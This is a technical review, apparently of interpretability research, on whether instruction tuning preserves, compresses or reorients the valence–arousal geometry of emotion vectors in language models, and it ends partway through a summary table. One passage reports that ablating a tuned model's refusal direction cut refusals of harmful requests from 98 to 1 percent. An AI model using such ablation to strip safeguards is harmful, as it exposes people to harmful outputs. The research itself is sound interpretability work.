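# Valence and Arousal Geometry of Emotion Representations Before and After Instruction Tuning

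## Valence, arousal and the two stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. Each hidden state can be treated as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Many concepts, including emotions, have a direction in that space, and the more a passage has to do with a concept, the further its hidden states tend to lie along that direction. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted directions for 171 emotions from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The directions for fear and anxiety were close together, the direction for joy pointed away from the one for sadness, and the overall arrangement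 resembled the one psychologists have drawn from people's judgments of emotion words.

Chat assistants of this kind are trained in two stages. The first produces a base model, which only continues text. The second turns the base model into an assistant, or tuned model, and can change how emotional the model sounds. This second stage may also change how the emotion directions are arranged, but reading the model's replies is not enough to tell whether it does.

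### The circumplex

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Excitement and calm are both pleasant, but excitement is high in arousal and calm is low. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger is high in arousal and sadness is fairly low. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, argued that emotion words form a rough circle on these two axes, called a circumplex. With pure pleasure at 0° and pure arousal at 90°, "excited" fell at 48.6° in his data, "sad" at 207.5° and "calm" at 316.2°. "Angry" fell between arousal and displeasure (180°).

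Russell found the circle using several methods. Thirty-six students sorted 28 emotion words into eight categories and arranged the categories around a circle with opposites facing each other. Ten of the students produced the exact order he had predicted. Another 34 sorted the same words into piles by similarity, and a scaling program turned the piles into a map without being constrained to a circle. A third map came from direct ratings of pleasure and arousal. Each map accounted for 94 or 95 percent of the variance in either of the others.

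Rotating the valence and arousal axes by 45° gives two new axes for the same circle of emotions, excitement–depression and distress–contentment. Russell regarded these as an equally good description. So if a language model's emotion directions vary most along a line halfway between valence and arousal, their underlying layout may still match the human one.

Those three maps record what people know about emotion words, not what they were feeling at the time. Russell also tested feelings by asking 343 students how well each word described their day so far. The layout was similar, but "sad", "gloomy" and "depressed" sat nearer to plain displeasure. A model trained on human writing has had plenty of exposure to the shared knowledge, so Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the human-like layout very surprising. They caution that it does not imply any subjective experience.

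Later psychologists kept the two dimensions. Barrett and Russell (1999), in *The Structure of Current Affect*, cited studies that found them in self-reports, in the meanings of emotion words across many cultures and in ratings of faces. How the two relate is less settled. Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, in *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, counted six relations that psychologists had proposed or assumed over a century, and judged the existing evidence inconclusive.

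### Human ratings as yardsticks

To call a direction in a model "valence", researchers need valence scores from people to set it against. Three sets of ratings matter here.

James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published the oldest set of ratings in 1977. It scores emotion terms on pleasure, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). Each scale had six pairs of opposite adjectives, and at least 27 people judged each of the terms that Russell reused in 1980. The set includes only 45 of Anthropic's 171 emotions.

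Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, collected ratings for a vocabulary that extends far beyond emotion terms. Online workers rated how they felt while reading each word on a nine-point scale, and nearly every word received at least 18 usable ratings for valence and as many for arousal. Raters agreed much more about valence. Split-half reliability, the agreement between average scores from two random halves of the raters, was .914 for valence and .689 for arousal. Noise in the ratings limits the correlation that even a perfect measure can reach with them. This limit is usually calculated as the square root of the reliability, which is about .96 for valence and .83 for arousal. A model could therefore score lower on arousal than on valence only because the arousal ratings are noisier. The two dimensions were also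 related, as people rated both very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones.

The largest set of ratings is the National Research Council Canada's NRC-VAD lexicon. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) gives scores from −1 to 1 for 55,001 words and phrases. About 20,000 come from a 2018 version, in which raters compared words with one another instead of placing them on a scale. For the new terms, raters chose among seven levels, which for valence ran from very negative to very positive feelings. They were told to pick the answer that most English speakers would agree with, whereas Warriner and colleagues had asked raters for their own reactions. This difference may help explain why the lexicon's split-half correlations reached .99 for valence and .98 for arousal. Mohammad also discarded raters who scored below 80 percent on control questions with known answers,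 which may have helped too. With ratings this consistent, noise in them is unlikely to explain a weak arousal correlation. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), which repeated Anthropic's procedure on Google's base model Gemma 2 27B, found 161 of the 171 emotions in the lexicon.

### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and adjust the network's weights (its internal numerical settings) until it predicts each next token well. Knowledge of emotion helps with this. As Sofroniew and colleagues point out, a frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, so a network that represents the customer's mood can predict the reply better. The resulting network is called a base model. When given a question, it may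 answer it or continue with more questions, as if the text were a page of exam problems.

The second stage usually combines several methods. One is instruction tuning, in which the model still learns by predicting the next token, but from a much smaller collection of requests paired with good answers. Almost all of this text is in the form of a helpful assistant responding to a user.

In preference tuning, a person or another model compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely and answers like the other less likely. This lets developers teach qualities, such as tone, that are easier to recognize than to write down.

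In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grades may come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences. In that case, reinforcement learning is a form of preference tuning. The grades may also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

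Developers' choices affect the assistant's emotional tone throughout training, even when the effect is unintended. A model trained on example answers in an even, courteous voice learns to use that voice. Raters then make it warmer if they favor warmth, or more reserved if they mark down gushing or complaint. Automatic tests of code don't measure tone, so any effect they have on it is accidental. Training sometimes targets emotion directly. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who used preference tuning to reduce expressions of distress in Google's Gemma 3 models.

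A tuned model usually starts from the base model's weights and keeps its architecture, so the two models' hidden states have the same length and researchers can compare them element by element. If only the base model and the final model are available, however, the comparison reflects the combined effect of every method used in the second stage, and researchers can't tell from it which method caused a change.

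### Extracting an emotion vector

The Anthropic study's procedure, which Hollowell later repeated on Gemma 2, starts with text that shows an emotion without naming it. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 paragraph-long stories, twelve for each emotion on each of 100 topics. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, and required the stories to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and the like. Without the ban, the direction for "afraid" might do little more than detect the word "afraid". All the emotions share the same topics, such as a towed car or a rejected manuscript, so the direction for grief cannot simply represent funerals. Anthropic did not release its stories, and Hollowell generated a new set to the same design, read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. None of the 300 contained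 the word for its emotion.

Researchers then run each story through the model under study and average the hidden states at a given layer over all tokens from the 50th onward. They skip the earlier tokens because a story's opening often sets the scene before any emotion is apparent, and they average so that no single striking word dominates the result. Sofroniew and colleagues and Hollowell both took their main results from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The stories can come from a different model than the one being studied. When a base model and its tuned version receive identical stories, a difference between their vectors cannot come from a difference in what each would have written. One limitation, as Hollowell notes, is that the results describe emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction.

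Next comes a subtraction. Let *m*(sad) be the average hidden state over all the stories about sadness, and *M* the grand mean, the average over all 171 emotions. The emotion vector is

*v*(sad) = *m*(sad) − *M*

Subtracting the grand mean *M* removes whatever the stories have in common, such as English prose, narrative form and Claude's habits of style. It also makes every vector depend on the list of emotions, because a different list would have a different grand mean. If tuning added the same vector to the hidden state of every token in every story, *m*(sad) and *M* would both shift by that vector and *v*(sad) would not change. Such a shift would therefore not show up in a comparison of the base and tuned models' emotion vectors, although it could change how strongly the hidden states align with those vectors.

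The remaining steps use principal component analysis. For a set of points, this method finds the direction along which the points vary most (PC1), then the direction at right angles to PC1 along which they vary most (PC2), and so on. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance.

Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that readings along the emotion vectors sometimes varied with things unrelated to emotion. To clean the vectors, they ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, took enough of the leading principal components of the hidden states to cover half the variance, and removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along them. Nobody has established what the removed components represent, though Hollowell guesses word frequency, length and formatting. In Hollowell's replication on base Gemma 2 27B, this step removed 18 percent of the variance in the emotion vectors and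 modestly improved the match with human ratings, from .68 to .72 for valence and from .62 to .67 for arousal. Hollowell removed each model's own neutral components before comparing the base and tuned models, so a small difference between the cleaned geometries could in principle come from the cleaning.

Principal component analysis then runs a second time, on the 171 emotion vectors themselves. It receives no human ratings. If PC1 orders the emotions from "terrified" to "cheerful", the order was already in the vectors. Researchers next correlate each emotion's position on PC1 with its human valence score, and its position on PC2 with its arousal score, which replaces an impression ("this looks like valence") with a number. Some precautions apply:

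- The sign of a component is arbitrary. Hollowell therefore oriented PC1 in advance so that emotions such as "cheerful" came out positive and "afraid" negative. Otherwise an apparent reversal between two models could be an accident of arithmetic.
- Shuffling the emotion labels thousands of times shows how large a correlation can arise by chance.
- With 45 rated emotions the estimate stays loose. The valence correlation of .72 in base Gemma 2 27B came with a 95 percent interval from .54 to .85.

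Principal component analysis orders directions by how much the data vary along them, regardless of what they mean, so valence and arousal need not line up exactly with the first two components. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, arousal corresponded to a mixture of PC2 and PC3 that varied by layer.

One weakness remains after all of these steps. Even with the word "afraid" banned, frightened characters can still be described as trembling, and words like "trembling" carry emotional information before the network has processed any context. To measure this effect, Hollowell ran the same procedure on the static token embeddings, a lookup table that supplies each token's starting numbers. PC1 already correlated with human valence at .48 in the embeddings, compared with .72 at the analysis layer. PC2 correlated with arousal at .18 in the embeddings and .67 at the analysis layer. Much of the valence axis could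 therefore come from word choice alone. The arousal axis depends far more on what the layers compute, so it is the more interesting one to watch when training changes those layers.

### Geometry, activation and output

A model's emotion geometry is the set of angles and distances among its emotion vectors. Instruction tuning may preserve this geometry, so that each emotion keeps its neighbors, opposites and relative distances. It may compress the geometry by drawing the emotions closer together, perhaps along arousal alone, so that "excited" and "calm" differ less than they did in the base model. Or it may reorient the geometry, so that the vectors point in new directions or the axis of greatest spread turns away from valence. These outcomes can occur together, and no single measure distinguishes them.

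A base model and its tuned version may have "sad" vectors that point the same way but differ in how active that direction is on a given text. For example, one of the test messages that Sofroniew and colleagues used comes from someone whose dog died that morning after fourteen years. On the last token before the reply, one model's hidden state may lie much further along the "sad" vector than the other's. Researchers measure this by projecting the hidden state onto the vector or by taking the cosine of the angle between the two. If they apply the same emotion vector to both models as a fixed probe, the difference between its readings on the same text is an activation shift. Anthropic's researchers used this method to compare training stages. They assumed that the directions had kept their meaning and did not measure whether they had moved, so their results are only indirect evidence about geometry.

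Output is the text the model writes, such as a tearful, warm or businesslike reply about the dog. The tuned model's output is flattened if it has less emotional range or intensity than the base model's would in the same setting. Weaker activation could cause this, and so could a change in the later layers, which turn hidden states into words. Sofroniew and colleagues also warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to conceal them. Its replies would then become flat even though the directions had not moved and were still active.

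## How to tell whether a geometry was preserved, compressed or reoriented

Researchers can compare a base model's emotion vectors with those of its tuned version in several ways, but each method misses some kind of change. A small example whose answer is known in advance helps show what each one misses.

Suppose a base model represents four emotions with only two numbers each, valence and then arousal:

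- excited (2, 1)
- calm (2, −1)
- angry (−2, 1)
- sad (−2, −1)

The four points average to zero, so they can serve as emotion vectors without adjustment. They form a rectangle twice as long along valence as along arousal.

Suppose tuning changes these coordinates in one of three ways. Halving every number would compress the rectangle but keep its shape. Halving only the arousal numbers would also be compression, but it would make the rectangle flatter, moving excited to (2, 0.5) and calm to (2, −0.5). Rotating the whole rectangle by 30 degrees would be a reorientation.

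### Measures of a single model

One common measure is the correlation between the emotions' positions on a principal component and human ratings. In the example, the variance is 4 along valence and 1 along arousal, so PC1 is valence and PC2 is arousal. If the human ratings match the base model's layout exactly, PC1's correlation with the valence ratings and PC2's correlation with the arousal ratings are both 1.

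The correlations with ratings are still 1 after any of the three changes. Halving arousal moves excited and angry from 1 to 0.5, and calm and sad from −1 to −0.5, but a correlation depends only on the pattern of the positions, not their size, so it cannot show compression. It also does not detect the rotation, because researchers run a separate principal component analysis on each model. The tuned model's axes turn by 30 degrees along with its emotions, so each emotion has the same position on the new axes as it had on the old ones.

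A correlation can also fall when the emotions have barely moved. If two components have almost the same variance, a slight change can swap or mix them. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found something similar across the layers of one tuned model, Google's Gemma-4-E4B, in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* PC1's correlation with valence ratings reached .83 in the earlier layers and collapsed around layer 18, but the overall similarity of the emotion layout between any two layers never fell below .73 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that the later layers still held the valence information, though a similarity of .73 leaves room for some loss. If PC2's correlation with arousal falls after tuning, researchers should check whether arousal has moved to PC3. Hollowell did this by predicting the arousal ratings from PC2 and PC3 together.

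Variance shares change when the geometry changes shape. In the example, PC1 has 80 percent of the variance (4 out of 5), and halving arousal alone raises its share to 94 percent. Halving both dimensions leaves the share at 80 percent, because both variances fall by the same factor.

The participation ratio turns all the shares into a rough count of the dimensions in use. With λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the variances along the components, it is

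(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 1 if a single component has all the variance, and *k* if *k* components share it equally. For the four emotions it is (4 + 1)² / (16 + 1), or 1.47, and halving arousal lowers it to 1.12. The ratio does not show which distinction between emotions has shrunk.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) used a similar count called effective rank, calculated from the entropy of the shares. In Tülu 3.1, an assistant built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, effective rank rose during instruction tuning and preference tuning, then fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The study measured hidden states in general, so its results do not show whether the emotion vectors spread out or drew together. The results do show that one training method can raise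 effective rank and another can lower it, so their effects could partly cancel out.

Researchers need the lengths of the vectors to detect uniform shrinkage. Each vector in the example has a length of √(2² + 1²), or 2.24, and halving the vectors reduces this to 1.12. These lengths are meaningful only relative to the size of the hidden states they come from, because most language models rescale their hidden states to a standard size before each layer uses them. If tuning halved every hidden state along with the emotion vectors, the later layers would receive much the same input as before. Hollowell instead correlated each emotion's vector length with its position on the components, which can show that some emotions' vectors lengthened relative to others, but not that all of them shrank by the same factor.

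### Comparing the layouts of two models

Researchers can also measure the angle between every pair of emotion vectors in a model. The cosine of the angle between excited and calm is (2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (√5 × √5), or .60. With 171 emotions, there are 14,535 pairs. Researchers can list the cosines in a table for each model and compare the two tables without matching up the models' axes.

Rotating the rectangle or shrinking it uniformly leaves every cosine the same. Halving arousal raises the cosine between excited and calm to .88, because they differ only in arousal, and lowers the cosine between excited and angry from −.60 to −.88.

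Even so, an overall score of how well the tables agree can stay very high when arousal loses half its range. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, used a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the cosines. Halving arousal in the example doesn't change that order, so the rank correlation is exactly 1. Hollowell treated each table as one long list of numbers and took the cosine between the two lists, which is .98 in the example. Real models have many more emotions and dimensions, so these figures will not carry over to them exactly.

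Jeong compared base and tuned versions of five small models on 21 emotions and found rank correlations from .918 to .985. This is good evidence that emotions kept their neighbors and opposites, but weak evidence against compression. The standard deviation of the cosines in the table, which Jeong also measured, is more useful for detecting compression. It changed by less than .01 in all five models, whereas halving arousal in the four-emotion example raises it from .68 to .86.

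Sampling noise also lowers the agreement between tables. To measure this effect, Hollowell repeatedly resampled the stories, rebuilt each model's table and checked how closely tables from the same model agreed. Tables can also use distances, which, unlike cosines, change when a geometry shrinks uniformly. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) bases its stress and distortion scores on distances.

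Procrustes alignment works directly on the emotion vectors. As *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains, it takes two sets of paired points, *X* and *Y*, and finds the rotation *R*, possibly with a reflection, that makes *XR* as close as possible to *Y*. A rotation cannot change any distance or angle within a set, so any remaining mismatch is a real difference in layout. Some versions also fit a single scale factor for the whole set. In the example, this method would recover the 30-degree rotation exactly and undo the uniform halving with a scale factor. It could not undo the halving of arousal, but the remaining mismatch would be only about 5 percent of the tuned vectors' total squared length, because a large loss on the weaker axis can leave only a small mismatch overall.

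The result also depends on which coordinates researchers align. Procrustes finds the 30-degree rotation when applied to the hidden-state vectors, but Hollowell's comparison of the valence–arousal planes aligned positions on each model's own PC1 and PC2. Running a separate principal component analysis on each model removes any rotation that all the emotions share, so this alignment would give 0 degrees in the example. A small angle means that the two models' axes have similar orientations relative to the emotions, but the axes may still point in different directions in the hidden-state space.

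With thousands of dimensions and only 171 emotions, a rotation has a lot of freedom to fit the data, so researchers test it on items left out of the fit. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a rotation fitted without the word "elephant" still carried one model's vector for that word toward the other model's. Hollowell tested emotions the same way, leaving out a fifth of them at a time.

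### Comparing directions directly

Comparing two unrelated models requires a fitted rotation because the axes of a hidden-state space are largely arbitrary. In principle, rotating every hidden state in a network and adjusting the weights to match would leave its output text unchanged. Models trained from different random starting points therefore end up with different axes, even if they have learned similar layouts. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) reports extremely low cosines between the raw hidden states of models with the same number of hidden dimensions.

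A tuned model inherits its base model's axes along with its weights. Tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so nearly the same weights produce and use the 500th number in a hidden state before and after tuning. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment* also cites earlier work showing that the inputs to a model's layers stay consistent during fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore take the cosine between the two models' "sad" vectors without first fitting a map between them. In the example, the 30-degree rotation gives a cosine of .87 for every emotion, so the cosine detects the common rotation that separate principal component analyses do not detect. Researchers cannot use it to compare models of different widths, such as Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, and Gemma 2 27B, with 4,608.

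*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compares how the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B represent truthfulness and refusal. The directions separating true from false statements had a high cosine similarity between the two models. When applied to the tuned model, a probe trained on the base model classified statements about cities with 95.9 percent accuracy, compared with 94.7 percent for a probe trained on the tuned model.

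The base and tuned models' refusal directions had a very low cosine. Removing the tuned model's refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 percent to 1 percent, whereas removing the base model's direction from the tuned model left them at 95 percent. Tuning can evidently preserve one direction and replace another in the same model, so researchers have to test emotion directions separately. However, a low cosine does not always mean that tuning reoriented an existing direction. The base model refused only 21 percent of the harmful requests, so it may never have had a well-formed refusal direction.

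The direct cosine assumes that the axes still play the same role after tuning. If tuning rotated the emotion vectors and adjusted the later layers to match, the cosine would fall even though the model still worked the same way. A high cosine also does not guarantee that the later layers still use the direction in the same way.

Fixed probes depend on the same assumption. Suppose a text about excitement has a hidden state exactly at the "excited" point, and researchers project it onto the base model's "excited" direction. After the 30-degree rotation, the reading falls to .87 of its original value, even though the tuned model represents excitement just as strongly. Halving arousal instead reduces the reading to .90. A lower reading could therefore come from rotation, from compression or from the text activating the emotion less strongly.

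| Measure in the four-emotion example | Base model | Everything halved | Arousal halved | Rotated 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of PC2 with arousal ratings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PC1's share of the variance | 80% | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| Participation ratio | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.12 | 1.47 |
| Length of each vector | 2.24 | 1.12 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| Cosine between excited and calm | .60 | .60 | .88 | .60 |
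| Cosine between base and tuned "excited" | 1.00 | 1.00 | .98 | .87 |
| Fixed-probe reading, relative to base | 1.00 | .50 | .90 | .87 |

Vector length, the excited–calm cosine and the direct cosine together distinguish the three changes. Real tuning may combine these changes or alter the representations of only some emotions.

### Differences that tuning did not cause

Even a well-chosen measure can mislead if something besides tuning differs between the two models. An example is the chat template, the markers that show a tuned model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Base models have had little or no training with these markers. If researchers add the template only for the tuned model, any difference they find may come from the markers. Hollowell gave both models the plain stories, without the template. This keeps the input identical, but it isn't the tuned model's usual format,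 so the comparison could miss a change that appears only in conversation.

The settings used to extract emotion vectors can matter more than tuning does. Jeong extracted vectors from text that two tuned models had generated themselves. Changing eight settings, including the chat template, the layer and the token position, lowered the rank correlation between tables from the same model to .02 or .03. When Jeong changed only the numerical precision, from 16-bit to 8-bit, the tables correlated at .527 in one model and .215 in the other. Comparisons between studies that used different settings are therefore unreliable.

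The choice of layer can also create or hide a difference. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, Hollowell found an arousal correlation of .499 at layer 17 and .656 at layer 18. For each model, Jeong chose the layer where the emotions were furthest apart in angle. For SmolLM2, one of the five families, this meant comparing a layer 54 percent of the way through the base model with one 46 percent of the way through the tuned model. This method could also hide some compression at the layer where the base model separated the emotions best.

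Cosines become unreliable when nearly all of a model's hidden states point the same way. Jeong measured this with unrelated neutral sentences such as "Today is Tuesday," whose hidden states had an average cosine of .997 in the base version of Google's Gemma 3 1B. The base model's emotion table correlated at only .19 with the tuned version's, and about as poorly with those of unrelated models. Jeong took this as a sign that tuning reorganizes emotion geometry when the base model's is still immature. But the base model's later layers were also numerically unstable at the precision used, which Jeong acknowledges may explain part of the result.

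The choice of model to write the stories affects arousal results the most. Van der Ben and colleagues had two tuned models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B, each write nine stories per emotion, then ran both models on both sets. With the Apertus stories, the correlation between PC2 and arousal was at most .21 in both models. With the Gemma stories, it reached .41 in Gemma and .45 in Apertus. They suggest that the Gemma stories may contain more arousal cues, but did not test this. If the stories given to a base model and its tuned version contain few arousal cues, neither model will show much of an arousal axis, and researchers could miss a real change in it.

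The number of rated emotions limits how precisely researchers can compare correlations, and Hollowell's main tests used only 45. Both models' correlations are calculated from the same 45 emotions, so they share much of their error, and a test that treats them as independent overstates the uncertainty in their difference. To account for this, Hollowell also drew random samples from the 45 and recalculated every model's correlation on each sample. For comparisons between model sizes, this cut the standard errors to about a quarter of their size. The results of the principal component analysis also depend on which emotions it includes. When Hollowell ran it on the 45 rated emotions instead of all 171, arousal moved from PC2 to PC3 in all six Gemma 2 models, both base and tuned.

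## Circumplex structure found in single models

Most researchers who study emotion geometry have examined one model at a time. Without comparing the same model before and after tuning, they cannot measure what tuning changed. But some of the models they examined are base models and others are tuned, so their results can show whether the circumplex appears without tuning.

### The same layout in a tuned Claude and a base Gemma

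In the layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a tuned model, that Sofroniew and colleagues studied most closely, PC1 correlated with human valence ratings at .81 and PC2 with arousal ratings at .66, across the 45 emotions in the 1977 ratings. PC1 ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. PC2 separated "enthusiastic" and "outraged" from "nostalgic" and "fulfilled", so it grouped emotions by intensity whether or not they were pleasant. Clustering the vectors alone produced recognizable families, such as joy with excitement and elation, or anger with hostility and frustration.

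Sofroniew and colleagues treated these results as a sanity check on their vectors. They expected that a much simpler embedding model might produce a similar layout from the same stories, or even from the emotion words alone.

In Hollowell's replication on base Gemma 2 27B, PC1 correlated with valence at .72 and PC2 with arousal at .67 at layer 31 of 46. None of 5,000 random shuffles of the emotion labels reached either figure. The two axes were also distinct, as PC1 correlated with arousal at only −.13 and PC2 with valence at −.02. PC1 accounted for 26.7 percent of the variance and PC2 for 13.4 percent, compared with about 27 and 14 percent in Claude. Individual emotions fell in the expected quadrants: "outraged" and "nervous" were unpleasant and activated, "playful" and "excited" pleasant and activated, "loving" and "hopeful" pleasant and calmer, and "depressed" unpleasant and calmer.

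Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, even though its result of .67 is closer to Claude's figure than the valence result is. To count as replicated, an axis had to hold across network depths and sets of emotions, which valence did. Arousal matched PC2 only in the later layers and only with the full list of 171 emotions.

### Axes fitted to ratings

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for valence and arousal dimensions in three tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. They used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labeled as neutral or with any of 27 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the last-token hidden states of its comments and subtracted the average for neutral comments.

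They also asked each model to rate the 27 emotion names for valence and arousal on scales from −1 to 1. Llama gave "joy" .90 for valence and .87 for arousal, and "sadness" −.80 and −.60. They then used ridge regression to find a direction among the emotion vectors that matched these ratings. Let *z* be an emotion's positions on the leading principal components and *y* its valence rating, both shifted to average zero. The regression chooses a list of weights *β*, one per component, that minimizes

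Σ (*y* − *z* · *β*)² + *λ*‖*β*‖²

The sum over the 27 emotions measures how far the weighted components are from the ratings. The second term penalizes large weights, which makes the regression less likely to fit noise. The weights define the valence axis as a combination of principal components, and a second regression gives the arousal axis.

In Llama, PC1 alone correlated with the valence ratings at .89, but no single component correlated with the arousal ratings above .54. The fitted axes reached .97 for valence and .87 for arousal. The Qwen models had similar correlations for valence and slightly lower ones for arousal (.79 and .81).

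The fitted correlations are higher than they would be on new emotions, because the regression was fitted to the same ratings used to compute them. With 27 ratings, an ordinary regression on ten meaningless predictors would typically reach a correlation of about .6. The ridge penalty reduces this overfitting but does not remove it.

The same difficulty affects the circle. Sun and colleagues projected the emotion vectors onto the two fitted axes and found a rough circle. They note that the method does not strictly guarantee one, since the ratings describe isolated words and the vectors come from whole comments. But they fitted the axes by regression to make the emotions' positions match the ratings, so the plot will largely reproduce the shape of the ratings. Llama's ratings cover little of the lower half of a circle. Only "sadness" and "disappointment" scored below zero on arousal, and the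 27 labels include nothing like "calm" or "bored".

Sun and colleagues measured how circular the layout was by fitting a circle and dividing the emotions' average distance from its center by the standard deviation of those distances. The ratio was 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3 8B and 2.76 for Qwen3 14B. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8, so only Llama's emotions clearly form a ring.

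Supervised axes can therefore show that a model's emotion vectors contain information about arousal. They are weak evidence for a circumplex, because a regression can find arousal even when it is not one of the main ways the emotions differ. Principal component analysis is a harder test because it does not use ratings, and in these models arousal was not among the leading components.

Sun and colleagues ran a better test of the fitted axes, using 44,728 words from the NRC-VAD lexicon that had played no part in the fitting. They ran each word through Llama and projected its hidden state onto the axes. The projections correlated with human ratings at .71 for valence and .23 for arousal. They suggest that the arousal correlation was lower because arousal depends on context, which a single word lacks, but the arousal axis may also have been less accurate to begin with. When they refitted the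 axes to human ratings instead of the models' own ratings, the cosine between the old and new valence axes was above .90 at every layer. For arousal they report only that it stayed above .65, which allows an angle of up to 49 degrees.

Both axes affected what Llama wrote. Adding the valence axis to its hidden states during 130 neutral writing tasks raised the valence of the text by .75 on a five-point scale, as scored by a separate model, and subtracting it lowered valence by .73. Adding the arousal axis raised arousal by .50, but subtracting it lowered arousal by only .16, and neither change had much effect on valence. These figures come from the strongest setting, which often made Llama produce abnormal output in other tests, so part of the change may reflect damaged text.

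### A V shape and a map of sparse features

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a different shape using the same Reddit comments. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B Instruct. The Llama model is instruction-tuned, and the other two appear to be base models, although Choi and Weber do not say so explicitly.

Researchers asked each model to name the emotion in a comment and kept the hidden states from the model's correct answers. For every pair of emotions, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of hidden states apart and used its accuracy as the distance between the emotions. They then used a scaling method to make a two-dimensional map that matched these distances as closely as possible. On the map, neutral comments were at the point of a V, and pleasant and unpleasant emotions spread out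 along its two arms. People's valence and arousal ratings of words form a similar shape, since very pleasant and very unpleasant words both tend to be rated as more arousing than neutral ones.

Choi and Weber rotated and rescaled each layer's map to fit human valence and arousal ratings. The fit was better than chance in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma, 17 of 32 in Mistral and 34 of 80 in Llama. Each model had identified the emotion correctly in only 14 to 21 percent of the comments, so the maps describe the comments that were easiest for it to classify.

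They also concluded that the emotions vary along many dimensions. Gemma's participation ratio was about 17, out of a maximum of 19 for 20 emotions. The choice of distance may account for much of this. Gemma's classifiers averaged more than 90 percent accuracy at every layer, so most distances probably fell within a narrow range. When all distances are nearly equal, the variance spreads almost evenly over the available dimensions. The match with human ratings does not depend on this choice, since it was still significant with cosine distance.

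The disagreement over whether emotions form a V or a circle may come mostly from the list of emotions used. GoEmotions has many intense emotions and almost no calm ones, so the bottom of a circle would be nearly empty and the rest could look like a V. With Anthropic's list, which includes "serene", "sleepy" and "bored", Hollowell found only a weak V in base Gemma 2 27B, where the correlation between how strongly pleasant or unpleasant an emotion was and its position on PC2 was .24.

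Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, mapped emotion representations in tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B in English and Chinese. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally, each feature has one recognizable meaning. For each of 26 emotions, they took up to ten words that people associate with it and collected every feature active on those words.

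This procedure was not very selective, collecting about half the dictionary (8,249 of 16,384 features) in the main English analysis of Gemma. The method that then reduced the features to a three-dimensional map also used the emotion labels, so some grouping by emotion was built in. All three dimensions correlated significantly with both valence and arousal, so the map has no separate axis for each. With more than 7,000 rated English words, even a correlation of about .05 would have been significant.

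In a more informative test, Wu and colleagues trained a program to predict human ratings of words from the features, then tested it on words it had not seen. It predicted valence better than arousal in both languages and both models. Some of this gap must come from the ratings, since the English ratings came from Warriner and colleagues, whose raters agreed less about arousal than about valence. Features shared by the English and Chinese emotion sets predicted the ratings about as well as the whole dictionary did. A program trained on one language also worked on the other, though less accurately.

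### Why arousal is more fragile

Results for both valence and arousal depend on the layer. Van der Ben and colleagues tracked PC1 across the layers of two tuned models and found opposite patterns. In Gemma-4-E4B, PC1's correlation with valence fell from .83 at layer 16 to .14 at layer 17 and stayed low for the rest of the network. In Apertus-8B, the correlation was close to zero through the first half of the network, rose sharply between layers 18 and 21, and then stayed high, peaking at .76.

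Anthropic's choice of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model would therefore have worked in Apertus but not in Gemma-4-E4B, where that layer is 28 and the correlation is at most .10. Valence may still be present in Apertus's early layers and in Gemma-4-E4B's layers after the drop, despite the low correlations there. On one set of stories, PC1's correlation with valence stayed between .089 and .094 from layer 2 to layer 14 of Apertus, probably because a single direction unrelated to valence dominated the variance in all of these layers. Valence could have been present on a smaller component, but van der Ben and colleagues report the correlation only for PC1.

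| Study | Model | Training | Emotions | PC1 and valence | Best single component and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
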